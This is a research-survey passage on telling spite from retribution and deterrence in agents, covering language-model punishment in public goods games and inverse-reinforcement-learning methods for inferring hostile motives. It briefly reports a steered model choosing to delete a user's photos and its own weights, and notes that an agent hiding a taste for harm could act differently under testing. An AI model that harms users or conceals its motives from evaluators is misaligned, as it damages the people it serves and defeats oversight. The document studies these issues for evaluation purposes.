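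Lulla and colleagues did not run a punishment game on these models, and the likely result is unclear. Someone who exploits others for personal gain won't necessarily give something up to hurt them. Lying in the study's deception task raised the liar's own payoff, but spending 5 points on a fine would lower it, so a Machiavellian model might refuse and punish less than an ordinary model. If the two punished equally, that might be because the Machiavellian model was selfish and not spiteful.

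A better check would train a separate model towards each motive. One might learn to agree with statements about enjoying anyone's losses, another with statements about making wrongdoers suffer, and another with statements about preventing future offenses. The training should contain no punishment games, since a model might otherwise repeat choices it had learned from them. Someone who doesn't know which model is which would then try to sort them by motive, based on how they play.

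The light versions and models trained on neutral questionnaires should be in the same pool, because false alarms matter as much as missed cases. Suppose one model in a hundred is spiteful, and the test flags 80% of spiteful models and 30% of the others. Among 1,000 models, it would flag 8 spiteful ones and 297 others, so fewer than 3% of the flagged models would be spiteful.

Researchers can also change a model's behavior without retraining it by *steering*, which means adding a chosen pattern to the model's internal activity while it runs. *The Pain Axis* (2026) steered Qwen 2.5 32B with a pattern associated with pain. In 75% of cases, the model then chose to delete a user's photos rather than do nothing, compared with 0% without steering and 13% with a random pattern.

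Such a steered model would probably fail a complier test, but a taste for harming others might not be the reason. With the same steering, it also chose to delete its own weights, the numbers that make up the model, in 75% of cases. A punishment test could detect this general destructiveness by adding a third option, in which the model pays as much as it would to fine someone but nobody else loses anything. A model with a taste for harming others has no reason to choose this option, while a generally destructive model might choose it as often as the fine.

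## Language models that punish in repeated public goods games

In the one-shot fairness games, language models readily fined players who had split money unequally, although there were no later rounds in which the models could benefit from the fine. When the same players meet again, fining a free rider can benefit the punisher. In repeated games, some people and some language models also fine the players who contribute most, which is harder to explain.

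### The game, and people who punish generosity

In a standard public goods game, four players stay together for ten rounds. Each round, every player gets 20 tokens and decides how many to put in a shared pot. Each token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to every player, so it is worth 1.6 to the group but only 0.4 to the player who gave it. If everyone contributes everything, each earns 32. A player who keeps all 20 tokens while the others contribute everything earns 44, and the others earn 24.

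The version with punishment adds a second stage to each round, in which players see what the others contributed and can pay 1 token to remove 3 from another player. The free rider in the example gained 12 tokens by withholding, so the enforcement minimum is 12 tokens of damage, which costs the punishers 4 tokens in total. A punisher receives 0.4 of every extra token that the target later contributes. Each token spent on fines therefore pays for itself once the target has contributed 2.5 extra tokens over the remaining rounds, which can't happen if the fine is imposed in the last round.

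*Antisocial punishment* means fining someone who contributed more than the punisher did. A wish to encourage contributions can't explain it, because if the target responds by giving less, the punisher loses 0.4 for every token withheld. Envy is also a poor explanation, because all players get the same amount from the pot, so within a round the target has less than the punisher. The game thus avoids a common weakness of the complier test, which is that the complier may be richer than the punisher.

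Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, compared 16 groups of participants around the world. People in some places fined only low contributors, while people in others fined high contributors just as much. In some groups, this antisocial punishment cancelled the benefit that punishment usually brings to cooperation. It was stronger in countries with weak norms of civic cooperation and a weak rule of law. *Understanding and addressing cultural variation in costly antisocial punishment* reports that many students in Muscat, Istanbul, Minsk and Athens paid to fine more generous players, unlike students in Boston, Melbourne, Chengdu and Zurich.

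Revenge is a common explanation for punishing people who did nothing wrong, but it can't account for every case. Free riders who have lost tokens to fines may hit back at the high contributors they suspect of fining them. But in a two-player stealing game described in *Exploring the Motivations for Punishment*, participants in India punished about ten times as often as participants in the United States when their partner had not stolen and so had given them nothing to avenge. Kuběna, Houdek and colleagues (2014), in *Justine Effect*, made revenge harder by putting players in groups of twelve and rematching them after every round, yet they still describe punishment of unusually self-sacrificing players. *Explaining Antisocial Punishment* notes that other researchers have suggested spite or extreme competitiveness as explanations.

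### Fines that don't raise contributions

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, had groups of four identical language models play this game with and without punishment. The study is mainly about how many steps ahead models reason about other players, and reports the punishment results in an appendix. All the models are from the Qwen 2.5 family and range from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

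In the table, the targeting slope is the change in punishment a player received for each extra token it contributed. A positive slope means higher contributors received more punishment. The last column gives the correlation between the punishment a model received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next.

| Model size (billions) | Final contribution, no punishment | Final contribution, with punishment | Change | Targeting slope, all rounds | Targeting slope, round 1 | Received and later given |
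|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.78 | 9.53 | −0.25 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| 1.5 | 12.99 | 10.79 | −2.20 | 0.62 | 1.41 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 11.45 | 9.12 | −2.32 | −0.01 | 0.01 | −0.03 |
| 7 | 15.56 | 13.59 | −1.97 | 0.54 | −0.54 | −0.13 |
| 14 | 12.47 | 10.29 | −2.18 | 0.41 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| 32 | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.51 | −0.25 | −0.30 | 0.04 |

In people, adding punishment raises final contributions by about 12 tokens. In the models, it lowered them slightly at every size.

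The contrast with people is real but somewhat exaggerated. Without punishment, human contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round in the data Teo used, a decline that punishment could have prevented, while the models' contributions stayed flat or rose. Even the 32B model, which contributed least, could have contributed only 11.99 more tokens, so none of the models could have matched the human increase.

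The size of the drop also depends on the prompt's word for the fine. The figures above come from games that used the word "deduction". When the prompt used the phrase assigning "points" instead, the 14B model's final contribution was 5.92, which is 6.55 below its level without punishment. With the word "fee", the 7B model contributed 16.03, slightly more than without punishment. Contributions fell in 15 of the 16 combinations of wording and model that Teo reports, so the direction of the effect is fairly consistent.

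*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found a similar failure in other models. Costly punishment lowered contributions in four of the nine models that allowed the comparison. Contributions fell more in models that punished more (rank correlation −0.84), and the two models whose contributions did not change never punished. The paper interprets this to mean that the models respond to punishment in the opposite way to people. But falling contributions could also lead to more punishment, since they leave more free riders to fine.

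### What the models knew when they punished

The 1.5B, 7B and 14B models punished higher contributors more, while the 32B model fined low contributors, as most people do. Teo argues that the antisocial punishment of high contributors is not revenge. The correlation between punishment received and punishment later given is close to zero at every size, and where the antisocial pattern is strongest, it appears in round 1, before anyone has been fined. Teo concludes that these models reflexively punish the most conspicuous contributor.

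The 7B model doesn't fit this account. In round 1 it targeted low contributors (−0.54), but its average over all rounds shows the antisocial pattern (0.54). Revenge would produce this kind of switch, though noise could too.

The correlations can't show whether the models retaliate, because the models may not have been told that anyone had fined them. Teo states that the appendix reproduces every prompt exactly. The punishment prompt includes each player's contribution, the price of the fine, and a statement that the targets won't know who fined them. It doesn't include the round number or any fines the model has received. A model that saw only this prompt had no information about being fined, so a correlation near zero doesn't show that it wouldn't have retaliated if told.

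The printed prompt doesn't explain how the pot pays out either. A model could read that member A "put 14 in the pot" without being told that this had earned everyone else money. None of the printed contribution prompts mentions punishment, so if they are complete, the threat of a fine could not have influenced contributions. The small drop must then have another cause, such as lower earnings in the history the models saw.

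Teo cautions that the result needs replication because the targeting slope changes direction between model sizes and shifts substantially with the wording. Teo also notes that the software that converted written answers into numbers recorded a zero whenever it failed to find a number, so the models may have punished more than the totals show. Even if these failures were random, the false zeros would flatten a slope. If the software failed on a third of the answers, a true slope of 0.9 would appear as 0.6. Teo nevertheless expects the false zeros to have little effect on the slopes and correlations.

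### Why a model might fine contributors

Spite can explain the positive targeting slopes only if the agent also has a reason to prefer punishing generous players. Each token spent destroys 3 tokens whoever the target is, so an unconditionally spiteful agent would fine free riders as heavily as contributors, and the targeting slope would be close to zero.

Pressure to conform gives a reason to fine generous players if most of the group gives little, because a very generous player then breaks the local norm and makes the others look selfish. People do enforce norms that are bad for them. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* reports that fines raised average contributions from 0.7 to 3.4 units in one variant of the game where contributing was the bad norm. But a conformist punisher should fine unusually low contributors too. Its fines would clearly rise with contributions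 only if it fined generosity more heavily than free riding, or if most of the outliers in its groups were generous.

The models may have misread the task. The prompt asks for a number from 0 to 10 for each member and shows contributions from 0 to 20. A small model could take this as a request to rate the contributions. If each of a player's three co-players gave it half a point per token contributed, each extra token would bring 1.5 points. The slope for the 1.5B model in round 1 was 1.41. The match may be a coincidence, but a misreading would explain why the pattern appears before any history exists and why a larger model doesn't show it. It explains the 14B model's behavior less well, because one would expect that model to understand the word "deduct".

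*The cost of noise* reports regressions in which people who punished antisocially still imposed smaller fines on targets who had contributed more. The 1.5B and 14B models imposed larger fines on those targets, so it is risky to apply explanations of human antisocial punishment to them.

It would help to script the other players in the prompt so that in some groups most give 5 tokens and one gives 15, and in others most give 15 and one gives 5. The prompt could also list the tokens each player *kept* instead of the tokens it gave. The information would be the same, but the free rider would have the largest number.

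| Explanation | One generous player among low contributors | One free rider among high contributors | Prompt lists tokens kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional spite | Fines everyone | Fines everyone | No change |
| Pressure to conform | Fines the generous player | Fines the free rider | No change |
| Revenge | Fines whoever it suspects of fining it | Fines whoever it suspects of fining it | No change |
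| Rating the numbers shown | Fines the generous player most | Fines the high contributors most | Switches to low contributors |
| Noise | No stable target | No stable target | No stable target |

A test for revenge would also require the prompt to report the fines the model had received. The experimenter could then follow *The cost of noise*, which jointly estimates how the fines a person imposes depend on the target's contribution, the punisher's own contribution and the punishment received in the previous round. This distinguishes a model that fines contributors after losing tokens from one that fines them regardless. Comparing repeated runs of the same setup would also help, because a slope that changes sign between runs can be explained without a motive.

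Before any of this, a separate copy of the model should take a quiz like the one suggested for the hidden-punishment prompts. The questions could cover how many tokens a player loses to a fine of 4 points, who earned most this round, and whether the model earns more or less if member A contributes more. If the model gets these wrong, its fines resemble the mistaken hits on unmarked players in the berry game. If it answers correctly and still fines contributors, a hostile motive is a much more likely explanation. The model might also recognize the game as a famous experiment, but the well-known result of that experiment is that players punish free riders, so imitation is less likely to explain fines on contributors.

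### Models that would rather reward

Larger models don't necessarily punish much when they have an alternative. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds. In each round, every copy first chose between a group with sanctions and a group without them. Those in the group with sanctions received 20 extra tokens, which they could keep or spend on other members. Each token spent either gave another member 1 token or took away 3.

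People in the experiment that inspired this design punished 1.66 times for every reward. The models' ratios ranged from 0.00 for GPT-4o to 0.88 for the reasoning model o3-mini on its highest setting. Llama-3.3-70B contributed about as much as people did, an average of 18.71 tokens against 18.3, but punished only 0.06 times for every reward. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt that the models understand deterrence.

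The ratios are evidence against unconditional spite, because a spiteful agent would never pay to make others richer and, at this price, would fine someone whenever its w exceeded one third. They are weaker evidence about retribution. In groups of GPT-4o or Llama, no agent contributed 5 tokens or fewer, so there were no serious free riders to punish. The ratios also leave out the amounts and the targets, so a model with a ratio of 0.5 might punish free riders and reward contributors, or do the opposite.

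Deterrence was less attractive here than in the four-player game. With seven members, each token in the pot returns only 0.23 to each of them, so a punisher recovers a token spent on fines only if the fines raise contributions by about 4.4 tokens. The researchers also reshuffled the players' labels every round, so a punisher could not track an offender from one round to the next. The target still saw the fines it had received, so a fine could change its behavior. But the threat seems to have mattered little to Llama, whose average contribution was 18.47 when fines cost three times as much to impose and 18.80 when they did a third of the damage. Each of these variations was a single run, as was the o3-mini result of 0.88.

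The models also explained their decisions, and GPT-4o categorized the explanations. Among the models that cooperated most, 85.3% of the explanations for fines and rewards mentioned encouraging cooperation, 35.2% mentioned fairness or morality, and 30.8% mentioned avoiding retaliation or punishment. In the trust game, people's stated wish for retribution was not related to their behavior, so the first two figures are weak evidence of motive. The third figure matters more because fear of retaliation can hide a taste for harm, as the Tilburg money-burning experiment suggested.

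In some simulations, the prompt tells agents to punish. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues, 2025), language-model agents shared restaurant bills. An agent could order a cheap meal, which helped the group, or an expensive one that the others partly paid for. The prompt assigned each agent a strategy, such as always cooperating and punishing defectors. The agents followed their strategies, and punishment encouraged cooperation. This is some evidence about how punishers affect a group, but very little about why they punish, since an agent told to punish needs no motive beyond following the instruction.

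"Moralists", one of the assigned strategies, punish both defectors and agents that fail to punish defectors. They can therefore punish an agent that always orders the cheap meal, because it left defectors unpunished. An observer who didn't know the rule could mistake this for antisocial punishment, as in the groups that zapped red planters.

### Punishment in the last round

The last round of a repeated game is a no-future test if the players know it is the last. An agent that fines outliers only to make them conform later should stop fining in that round, and so should an agent that punishes only to deter.

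The punishment prompt that Teo prints can't be used for this test because it has no round number. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) uses a more suitable prompt, which gives the length of the game as ten rounds and sets each model's sole objective as maximizing its own total score. A model that keeps track of the rounds and still spends points on a fine in round ten lowers the score it was instructed to maximize, with no later round in which to recover the points.

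To rule out habit, the experimenter should check whether the model's contributions also change in the final round. In Teo's games, they usually didn't. Even when a prompt announced the final round, the 32B model contributed its usual amount at all but one of the randomness settings, so we could learn almost nothing from its final-round fines. The test is more promising for stronger models. In a 2026 benchmark by Affonso, which Teo cites, models from several companies stopped cooperating in the last round of a finite game.

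Suppose such a model spends an average of 4 tokens per round on fining a scripted free rider in the middle of the game, and 1 token in round ten, the last round. Most of its punishment then looks like deterrence, but deterrence can't explain the token it spends in the last round. If its spending rises in the last round instead, the model may have punished less earlier to avoid retaliation, since nobody can retaliate after the game ends. Using scripted targets that never fine anyone, and telling the model so, would remove that motive from every round.

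### Punishment after the target has made amends

If a free rider has compensated the others and seems likely to contribute from now on, a further fine could achieve less. An agent that punishes to deter therefore has less reason to fine it, while a spiteful agent has as much reason as before.

*From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this with current models. Two copies of a model were told that one of them, the offender, had just defected in a Prisoner's Dilemma while the other, the victim, had cooperated. The offender had a penalty of 0 points and the victim had 10. The offender could apologize and also take over some of the victim's penalty, and then both chose their next move. Each model went through this 30 times, and the offender apologized every time.

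| Model | Trials with compensation | Average points taken over | Victim cooperated after compensation | Victim cooperated after an apology alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29 of 30 | 4.4 | 29 of 29 | Only one trial |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 of 30 | 5.0 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 of 30 | 3.7 | 6 of 14 | At least 9 of 16 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 of 30 | 3.5 | 1 of 30 | No trials |

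Gemini's behavior seems to have depended heavily on compensation, while Mistral almost always defected after receiving it. But offenders chose whether to compensate, so Ufeoshi and colleagues caution that the results don't show the effect of compensation itself. Gemini's average transfer of 5 points also left both players with the same penalty, which would satisfy envy as well as a sense of justice.

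More importantly, the victims' defections were not costly punishment, because defecting lowered a player's own penalty by at least 2 points whatever the other player did. A selfish victim would defect without any wish to punish, and a cautious one would defect to avoid another loss of 10, so Mistral's refusal to cooperate isn't evidence of a grudge.

A better test would make the victim pay to impose a fine that brings it nothing. In the last round of a public goods game, three players could contribute 20 tokens each while a scripted free rider keeps all of its own, so that the free rider ends up with 44 tokens and the others with 24 each. Before anyone can impose a fine, the experimenter would pick one of three continuations at random. In the first, nothing happens. In the second, the computer gives each contributor 20 tokens, so that everyone has 44. In the third, the free rider gives 5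 tokens to each of the others, so that everyone has 29.

| Motive | No amends | Computer closes the gap | Free rider closes the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Spares | Spares | Spares |
| Envy | Fines | Spares | Spares |
| Retribution | Fines | Fines | Fines less, if amends count |
| Unconditional spite | Fines | Fines | Fines |

A similar design could separate the explanations for punishing generous players. A scripted player contributes more than anyone else in every round, fines the model in one round, and refunds the loss in the next. The refund should reduce the model's fines against this player if they were revenge, but not if the model objects to the player's generosity or mistakes fines for ratings.

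## Can behavior identify motive? Inferring hostility from play with different partners

A choice depends on both what an agent wants and what it believes, so an experimenter who sees only the choice has to assume one to infer the other. Suppose an agent pays up to 3 points to fine a player in a game described as one-shot, and the fine destroys 10 points. A harm-seeker that values each destroyed point at 0.3 points (w) would do this, because the fine is worth 0.3 × 10 = 3 points to it. A deterrer would do the same if it didn't believe the game was one-shot. Suppose it thinks it has a 0.375 chance of meeting the player again (m), expects the fine to lower the chance of another violation by 0.4 (Δ), and would lose 20 points from that violation (L). The fine is then worth 0.375 × 0.4 × 20 = 3 points to it.

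### Disbelief or a taste for harm

The cost-benefit model gives two ways to separate these agents. Doubling L raises only the deterrer's limit, and doubling the damage without improving deterrence raises only the harm-seeker's. The experimenter can also change or measure an agent's belief that the players will meet again. If the deterrer learns from experience that players never meet again, it stops paying to punish, while the harm-seeker still pays up to 3 points. To measure the belief, the experimenter can sell a ticket that pays 10 points if the players meet again, which is worth 3.75 points to the deterrer and nothing to the harm-seeker.

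Changing L also works for an agent with both motives. Suppose its limit rises from 3 to 4.5 points when L doubles. Deterrence must have accounted for 1.5 of the original 3 points. The other 1.5 points came from destroying 10, so w is 0.15. This calculation doesn't require m or Δ.

But an agent that doubts the sentence "you will not meet again" may also doubt one about how much it would lose from a violation. Experience is more convincing, provided the agent can represent the truth. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) models an AI that acts rationally on a world model that can't capture its real situation. Such an agent settles on whichever of its available beliefs best fits the evidence. If every game it can represent includes at least a 0.2 chance of meeting again, a thousand one-shot games will lower m only to 0.2. The agent will still give up as much as 0.2 × 0.4 × 20 = 1.6 points per fine, and an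 experimenter who thought the agent had learned the truth would infer a w of 0.16.

The ticket has a different weakness, because the agent may bet on one belief and fine on another. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) looks for ways to test whether a language model's reported beliefs account for its actions. Such tests still leave some ambiguity, since a model that fines more when the prompt mentions next week may expect to meet the player again or may just prefer fining in such prompts. The paper finds no observable difference between having a belief about a fact and having preferences that vary with the evidence for it, and chooses to count both as belief.

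*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) infers an agent's preferences, false beliefs and biases together from its moves around a small grid, and warns that a model can predict a person's choices accurately and still misidentify what the person values. The deterrer and the harm-seeker above are an example, since both descriptions predict every choice until the experimenter changes the game.

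### Working back from behavior to reward

*Inverse reinforcement learning* looks for the reward that would produce an observed behavior, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the reward and produces the behavior. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe how economists independently developed nearly the same mathematics. The largest published application Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travelers weigh traffic, distance, hills and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%.

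The usual approach assumes that an agent chooses better actions more often, but not always. An observer can then infer how much the agent values an action from how often the agent chooses it. Under the standard formula, with a typical scaling, an agent that chooses one of two actions 82% of the time values it 1.5 points more than the other.

Many rewards lead to the same behavior. A reward that is equal everywhere makes every action equally good, so it is consistent with anything an agent does. Less obvious cases can make an agent look as if it enjoys harming others. Consider two agents that can fire a beam to freeze another player for one step. The first neither gains nor loses points by firing. The second gains 9 points whenever it fires and loses 10 points on the next step if the target is frozen. If a point one step later is worth 0.9 points now, the later loss exactly cancels the gain.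 When every shot hits, the two agents fire equally often, although the second agent's reward appears to strongly favor firing.

Changing the partner can reveal the difference between the two agents. If the new partner dodges half of the shots, the second agent still gains 9 points each time it fires but incurs the later loss only half the time. Firing is now worth an average of 9 − 4.5 = 4.5 points to the second agent, but still nothing to the first.

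### A weight on other players' rewards

Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, use this idea to infer hostility. In a group of n players, they assume that player i maximizes

Rᵢ = rᵢ + [λᵢ/(n−1)] × Σ rₖ

where the sum runs over the other players. Here rᵢ is what the player gets for itself. Villin and Dimitrakakis call it the intrinsic reward, but it isn't a designer's addition to the game's payoffs. The weight λ is positive for an agent that wants others to do well, zero for a selfish one and negative for a hostile one. With two players, λ = −0.3 means the same as a taste for damage w of 0.3. With five, λ would have to be −1.2 for the agent to put that much weight on each of the others.

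The observer knows neither r nor λ. Suppose a cook often blocks the serving counter. It may like standing there, or it may want to stop its partner from serving. With a partner who loses 4 points when blocked, the cook blocks 82% of the time, so blocking is worth 1.5 points to it. A cook that values the spot at 1.5 points and has no hostility would block this often, and so would one that doesn't care about the spot and has a λ of −0.375.

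Now the cook works with a partner who loses only 1 point, and it blocks 68% of the time, which makes blocking worth 0.75. Reducing the partner's loss by 3 points reduced the value of blocking by 0.75, so λ is −0.25. The partner's 1-point loss therefore accounts for 0.25 points of blocking's current value, and the remaining 0.5 points come from the cook's own liking for the spot.

This calculation used the partners' losses, which the observer doesn't know at first. Villin and Dimitrakakis therefore infer all the agents' rewards together from their behavior. They prove that play in a single group leaves rewards ambiguous, as in the freezing example, even if the observer knows every λ. But if there is one more agent than the game has places, and each agent appears in two sufficiently different groups, the observer can recover every λ exactly and every r up to an added constant. Adding the same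 number to all of an agent's rewards changes none of its choices, so the constant doesn't matter. Under these conditions, knowing λ in advance would not reduce the ambiguity any further.

"Sufficiently different" has an exact meaning. For each of the agent's actions a, let T₁(a) and T₂(a) be tables of how likely each state of the game is to lead to each other state, given how the partners in the first and second group play. The condition concerns the matrix with one row of blocks

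[ I − γT₁(a)   I − γT₂(a) ]

for every action, where I is the identity matrix and γ is the discount on later reward. Its rank, the number of independent constraints it contains, must be 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. If both groups play identically, the right half repeats the left and the rank can't exceed |S|, so the second group adds nothing.

The proof also assumes that the partners' rewards depend on how the game is played. If the partners had nothing to gain or lose, hostile and friendly agents would act alike, even if the partners played very differently from one another.

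### Random games and antisocial cooks

Villin and Dimitrakakis tested two methods on simulated agents. The direct method assumes an exact model of how agents choose and searches for rewards that would make the recorded play likely. The two-step method first estimates each agent's policy, then looks for rewards that would make those policies nearly optimal.

The first set of games had three players and 512 states, with randomly generated rules and λ between −5 and 5. On a scale where random guessing scores 1, the two-step method's error in λ was 0.024 with data from four different groups and 0.352 with the same amount of play from one group. The direct method's errors were 0.040 and 0.059, so it was accurate even with one group. This is consistent with the theorem because the direct method used the same model of choice that had generated the data, and its starting assumptions about likely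 rewards could favor one of several explanations that fit.

The second experiment was a small kitchen based on the video game Overcooked, with 3,420 states. Three cooks took turns working in pairs. One earned a point for delivering soup, another for cooking it and the third for both. Each was selfish or slightly antisocial, with a λ between −0.25 and 0, and could obstruct its partner, for example by blocking the pot. The rank condition would require 6,839 independent constraints here, and Villin and Dimitrakakis acknowledge that it is hard to verify in practice.

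After inferring the cooks' rewards, the researchers replaced one cook with an AI partner and varied its λ from hostile to altruistic. The table's last column shows how far the remaining cook's results were from those it would have had with a partner that knew the true rewards. MAMQL, an earlier method, used data from only one pair.

| Method | Error in λ | Error in own rewards | Error in the cook's results |
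|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step, three pairs | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.025 |
| Two-step, one pair | 0.076 | 0.225 | 0.330 |
| MAMQL, one pair | 0.080 | 0.330 | 0.450 |
| Copying the observed behavior | Not estimated | Not estimated | 0.548 |

When the AI partner used MAMQL's estimates, making it more altruistic didn't help the cook and sometimes hurt the cook. If an observer mistakes a cook's hostility for something the cook enjoys, a partner that tries to please the cook pursues the wrong goals.

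The error in λ is harder to interpret. If random guesses range from −5 to 5, the interval that the methods searched, a score of 0.008 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.26, which is as large as the whole range of the cooks' true values. The estimates would then show that the cooks were nearly selfish, but not which of them were hostile. If the guesses came from the cooks' own range, the typical error would be only 0.01, but then even MAMQL would have been accurate to within 0.03, which fits poorly with its other results. So these scores probably don't show that the method can detect a w of 0.2 or 0.3, the level at issue in many punishment games.

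All of these agents also had rewards of exactly the form the methods assumed. The experiments show that inference can work when the model of the agent is right, but they don't test whether that model describes people, language models or ordinary reinforcement learners.

### What a single weight leaves out

Villin and Dimitrakakis assume that an agent has the same weight λ towards everyone, whatever they have done. This assumption fits unconditional spite, but a retributive agent has a negative weight only towards wrongdoers, for example −0.6 towards a player that has just broken a rule and zero towards everyone else.

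If the game's state doesn't record violations, the best single λ will fall between −0.6 and zero and would wrongly predict that the agent also harms compliers. If the state does record violations, r can depend on them, so the inference can also fit the data with a λ of zero and a private reward for firing at violators. The bounty hunters in the berry game fit that description too, so the method would not distinguish retribution from a built-in reward for enforcement. Villin and Dimitrakakis leave weights that depend on past behavior to future work.

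The model also assumes that agents know one another's rewards. A hostile cook might block the counter because it wrongly believes its partner is rewarded for delivering soup. If the partner is actually rewarded for cooking, the hostile cook will look harmless. A well-meaning agent can also harm a partner by misjudging its rewards, which may be why some of the benevolent learners that Mohamed and colleagues trained fined heavily. An observer who assumed that these learners knew each other's rewards could easily infer that they were hostile.

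The method can mistake deterrence for hostility when the benefit of punishing arrives after the recording ends. Self-interest can explain a fine that makes the target behave better later in the same game. But if the improvement comes the following week, the data contain only losses for the punisher and the target, and a negative λ may be the best explanation available.

An observer can also misjudge the motives of agents that are still learning. Early in training, the berry-game agents often hit compliers by accident, and an observer who assumed their play was near-optimal would have concluded that they were spiteful. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies how to infer the reward of an agent that is still improving. It proves guarantees for some methods and kinds of learner, and shows that in other cases no guarantee is possible.

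The most general objection is that inferring motive from behavior requires an assumption about how rationally the agent chooses. An agent that fines compliers may like their losses and choose well, or it may dislike their losses and reliably choose the worst option by its own standards. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behavior alone can't uniquely separate an agent's reward from its way of planning, no matter how many environments the observer sees. Preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem, because some wrong explanations are also simple, and acting on them would have bad results by the agent's true preferences.

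This doesn't conflict with the theorem on different groups, which assumes that agents choose nearly optimally. Armstrong and Mindermann show that an observer has to make some assumption of that kind, because the observations can't establish it. Few people would seriously propose that an agent always does the opposite of what it wants, but more ordinary mistakes, such as overestimating how well a fine deters, are much harder to rule out.

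### What settled play hides

When deterrence works, nobody breaks the rule and nobody gets fined, so there is little behavior to analyze. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2025) examines a simpler version of this problem. Two hunters can each go after a stag, which they can only catch together, or a hare, which one can catch alone. An observer sees both hunt the stag, which is a *Nash equilibrium* because neither would gain by switching alone.

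The observation shows only that each hunter does at least as well with the stag as with the hare when the other hunts the stag. The rewards in every other situation could be anything. The hunters might lose 10 points each if both chased hares, or one might prefer the stag whatever the other did. Similarly, a group's compliance under a threat of punishment shows that the threat is sufficient, but not what the punisher would gain from carrying it out.

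Payoffs are easier to infer when hunters occasionally make mistakes. Freihaut and Ramponi also consider two hunters who go after the stag only 78% and 89% of the time. If both have the same payoffs, each hunter's choices provide evidence about those payoffs with a different partner. An observer who knows how strongly rewards influence their choices can calculate the differences between payoffs, though not the individual payoffs: the stag is worth 3 points more than the hare when the other hunts the stag, and 1 point less when the other hunts the hare.

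Even then, without further assumptions, the observer can infer only the agent's average payoff from an action, taken over what the partner might do. Suppose an agent has to decide whether to fine a partner before seeing whether the partner complies. A retributive agent gains 4 points from fining a violator and loses 1 from fining a complier. If the partner violates the rule one time in five, fining is worth 0.2 × 4 − 0.8 × 1 = 0 on average, so the agent acts like one that doesn't care either way.

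Freihaut and Ramponi show that rewards can be identified from behavior, up to a constant, in zero-sum games where the reward splits into one part for each player's action. But this split rules out retribution, because a fine would be worth the same to the punisher whatever the target had done.

### Choosing which behavior to observe

An observer may not need to know an agent's exact reward. In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026) ask whether an estimate is good enough to act on, a property they call *strategic identifiability*. In their model, a leader commits to a strategy and a follower with an unknown reward responds. For example, a ranger service chooses where to patrol, knowing that poachers will adapt. Errors in the rangers' estimate of the poachers' reward don't matter if the rangers still choose nearly the best patrol.

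Passive observation can fail even by this standard. Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games, if the leader keeps to a single strategy, no amount of data can guarantee a good decision with better than even odds. The fining example shows why. An experimenter who only ever watched the agent with a target that violates one time in five would never learn whether the agent is retributive. With a target that violates half the time, fining is worth 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 points to the retributive agent and still nothing to the indifferent one.

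Their algorithm therefore chooses the leader's next strategy based on what it would reveal about the follower. The loss from acting on the estimate shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations, so halving the loss takes about four times as much data. They prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors. In simulated anti-poaching games, the algorithm roughly matched or beat every alternative they tried.

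This supports testing agents in chosen situations instead of searching ordinary logs for signs of hostility. However, the algorithm covers only two-player games in which each player moves once, and the experimenter has to list in advance the features that the reward may depend on. If the list includes the target's loss and the target's violation but not the combination of the two, the algorithm can't represent retribution. The algorithm also assumes that the follower responds to each strategy according to its real reward, but an agent that wanted to conceal a taste for harm could behave differently during the experiment.

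### A taste for harm as a commitment

Deterrence and harm-seeking have so far been rival explanations, but training may connect them, because a taste for harm can make an agent better at deterring.

Suppose a rival can take 8 points from an agent in a single encounter, and the agent can then give up 3 points to destroy 10 of the rival's. A selfish agent wouldn't do this, because it can't recover the 8 points and the two will never meet again, so a rival that knows the agent is selfish takes the points. An agent with a w of 0.4 values the rival's loss at 4 points, so it would give up the 3. If the rival knows this, it expects to end up 2 points worse off and leaves the agent alone. The harm-seeking agent keeps its 8 points without having to punish anyone, so training that rewarded only the agent's own points would favor it over the selfish one.

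Macé and colleagues list this as one of four ways training might produce spite. Economists study the same mechanism under the name *indirect evolutionary approach*. In their models, people pursue whatever preferences they have, and the preferences that bring the most material success spread. As *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021) explains, a social preference affects success directly, by changing what the person who holds it does, and indirectly, by changing how others respond. A small departure from selfishness causes only a tiny direct loss. Suppose a departure of size x directly loses a person x² points but gains them 0.2x points because others become more cautious. At x = 0.01, the loss is 0.0001 and the gain is 0.002. Selection could therefore favor a taste for harm that is too weak for an experiment with expensive fines to detect.

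The indirect gain depends on others recognizing the preference. *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020) points out that this approach, which economists have also used to explain spite, assumes that preferences are at least partly visible, which makes mimicry possible. In the example above, an agent could look vengeful without ever spending points on a fine. Stealing gains a rival 8 points and a fine takes away 10, so rivals refrain from stealing only while at least 80% of vengeful-looking agents are truly vengeful. Below that share, stealing is profitable again, and the agents that carry out their threats are worse off than the mimics.

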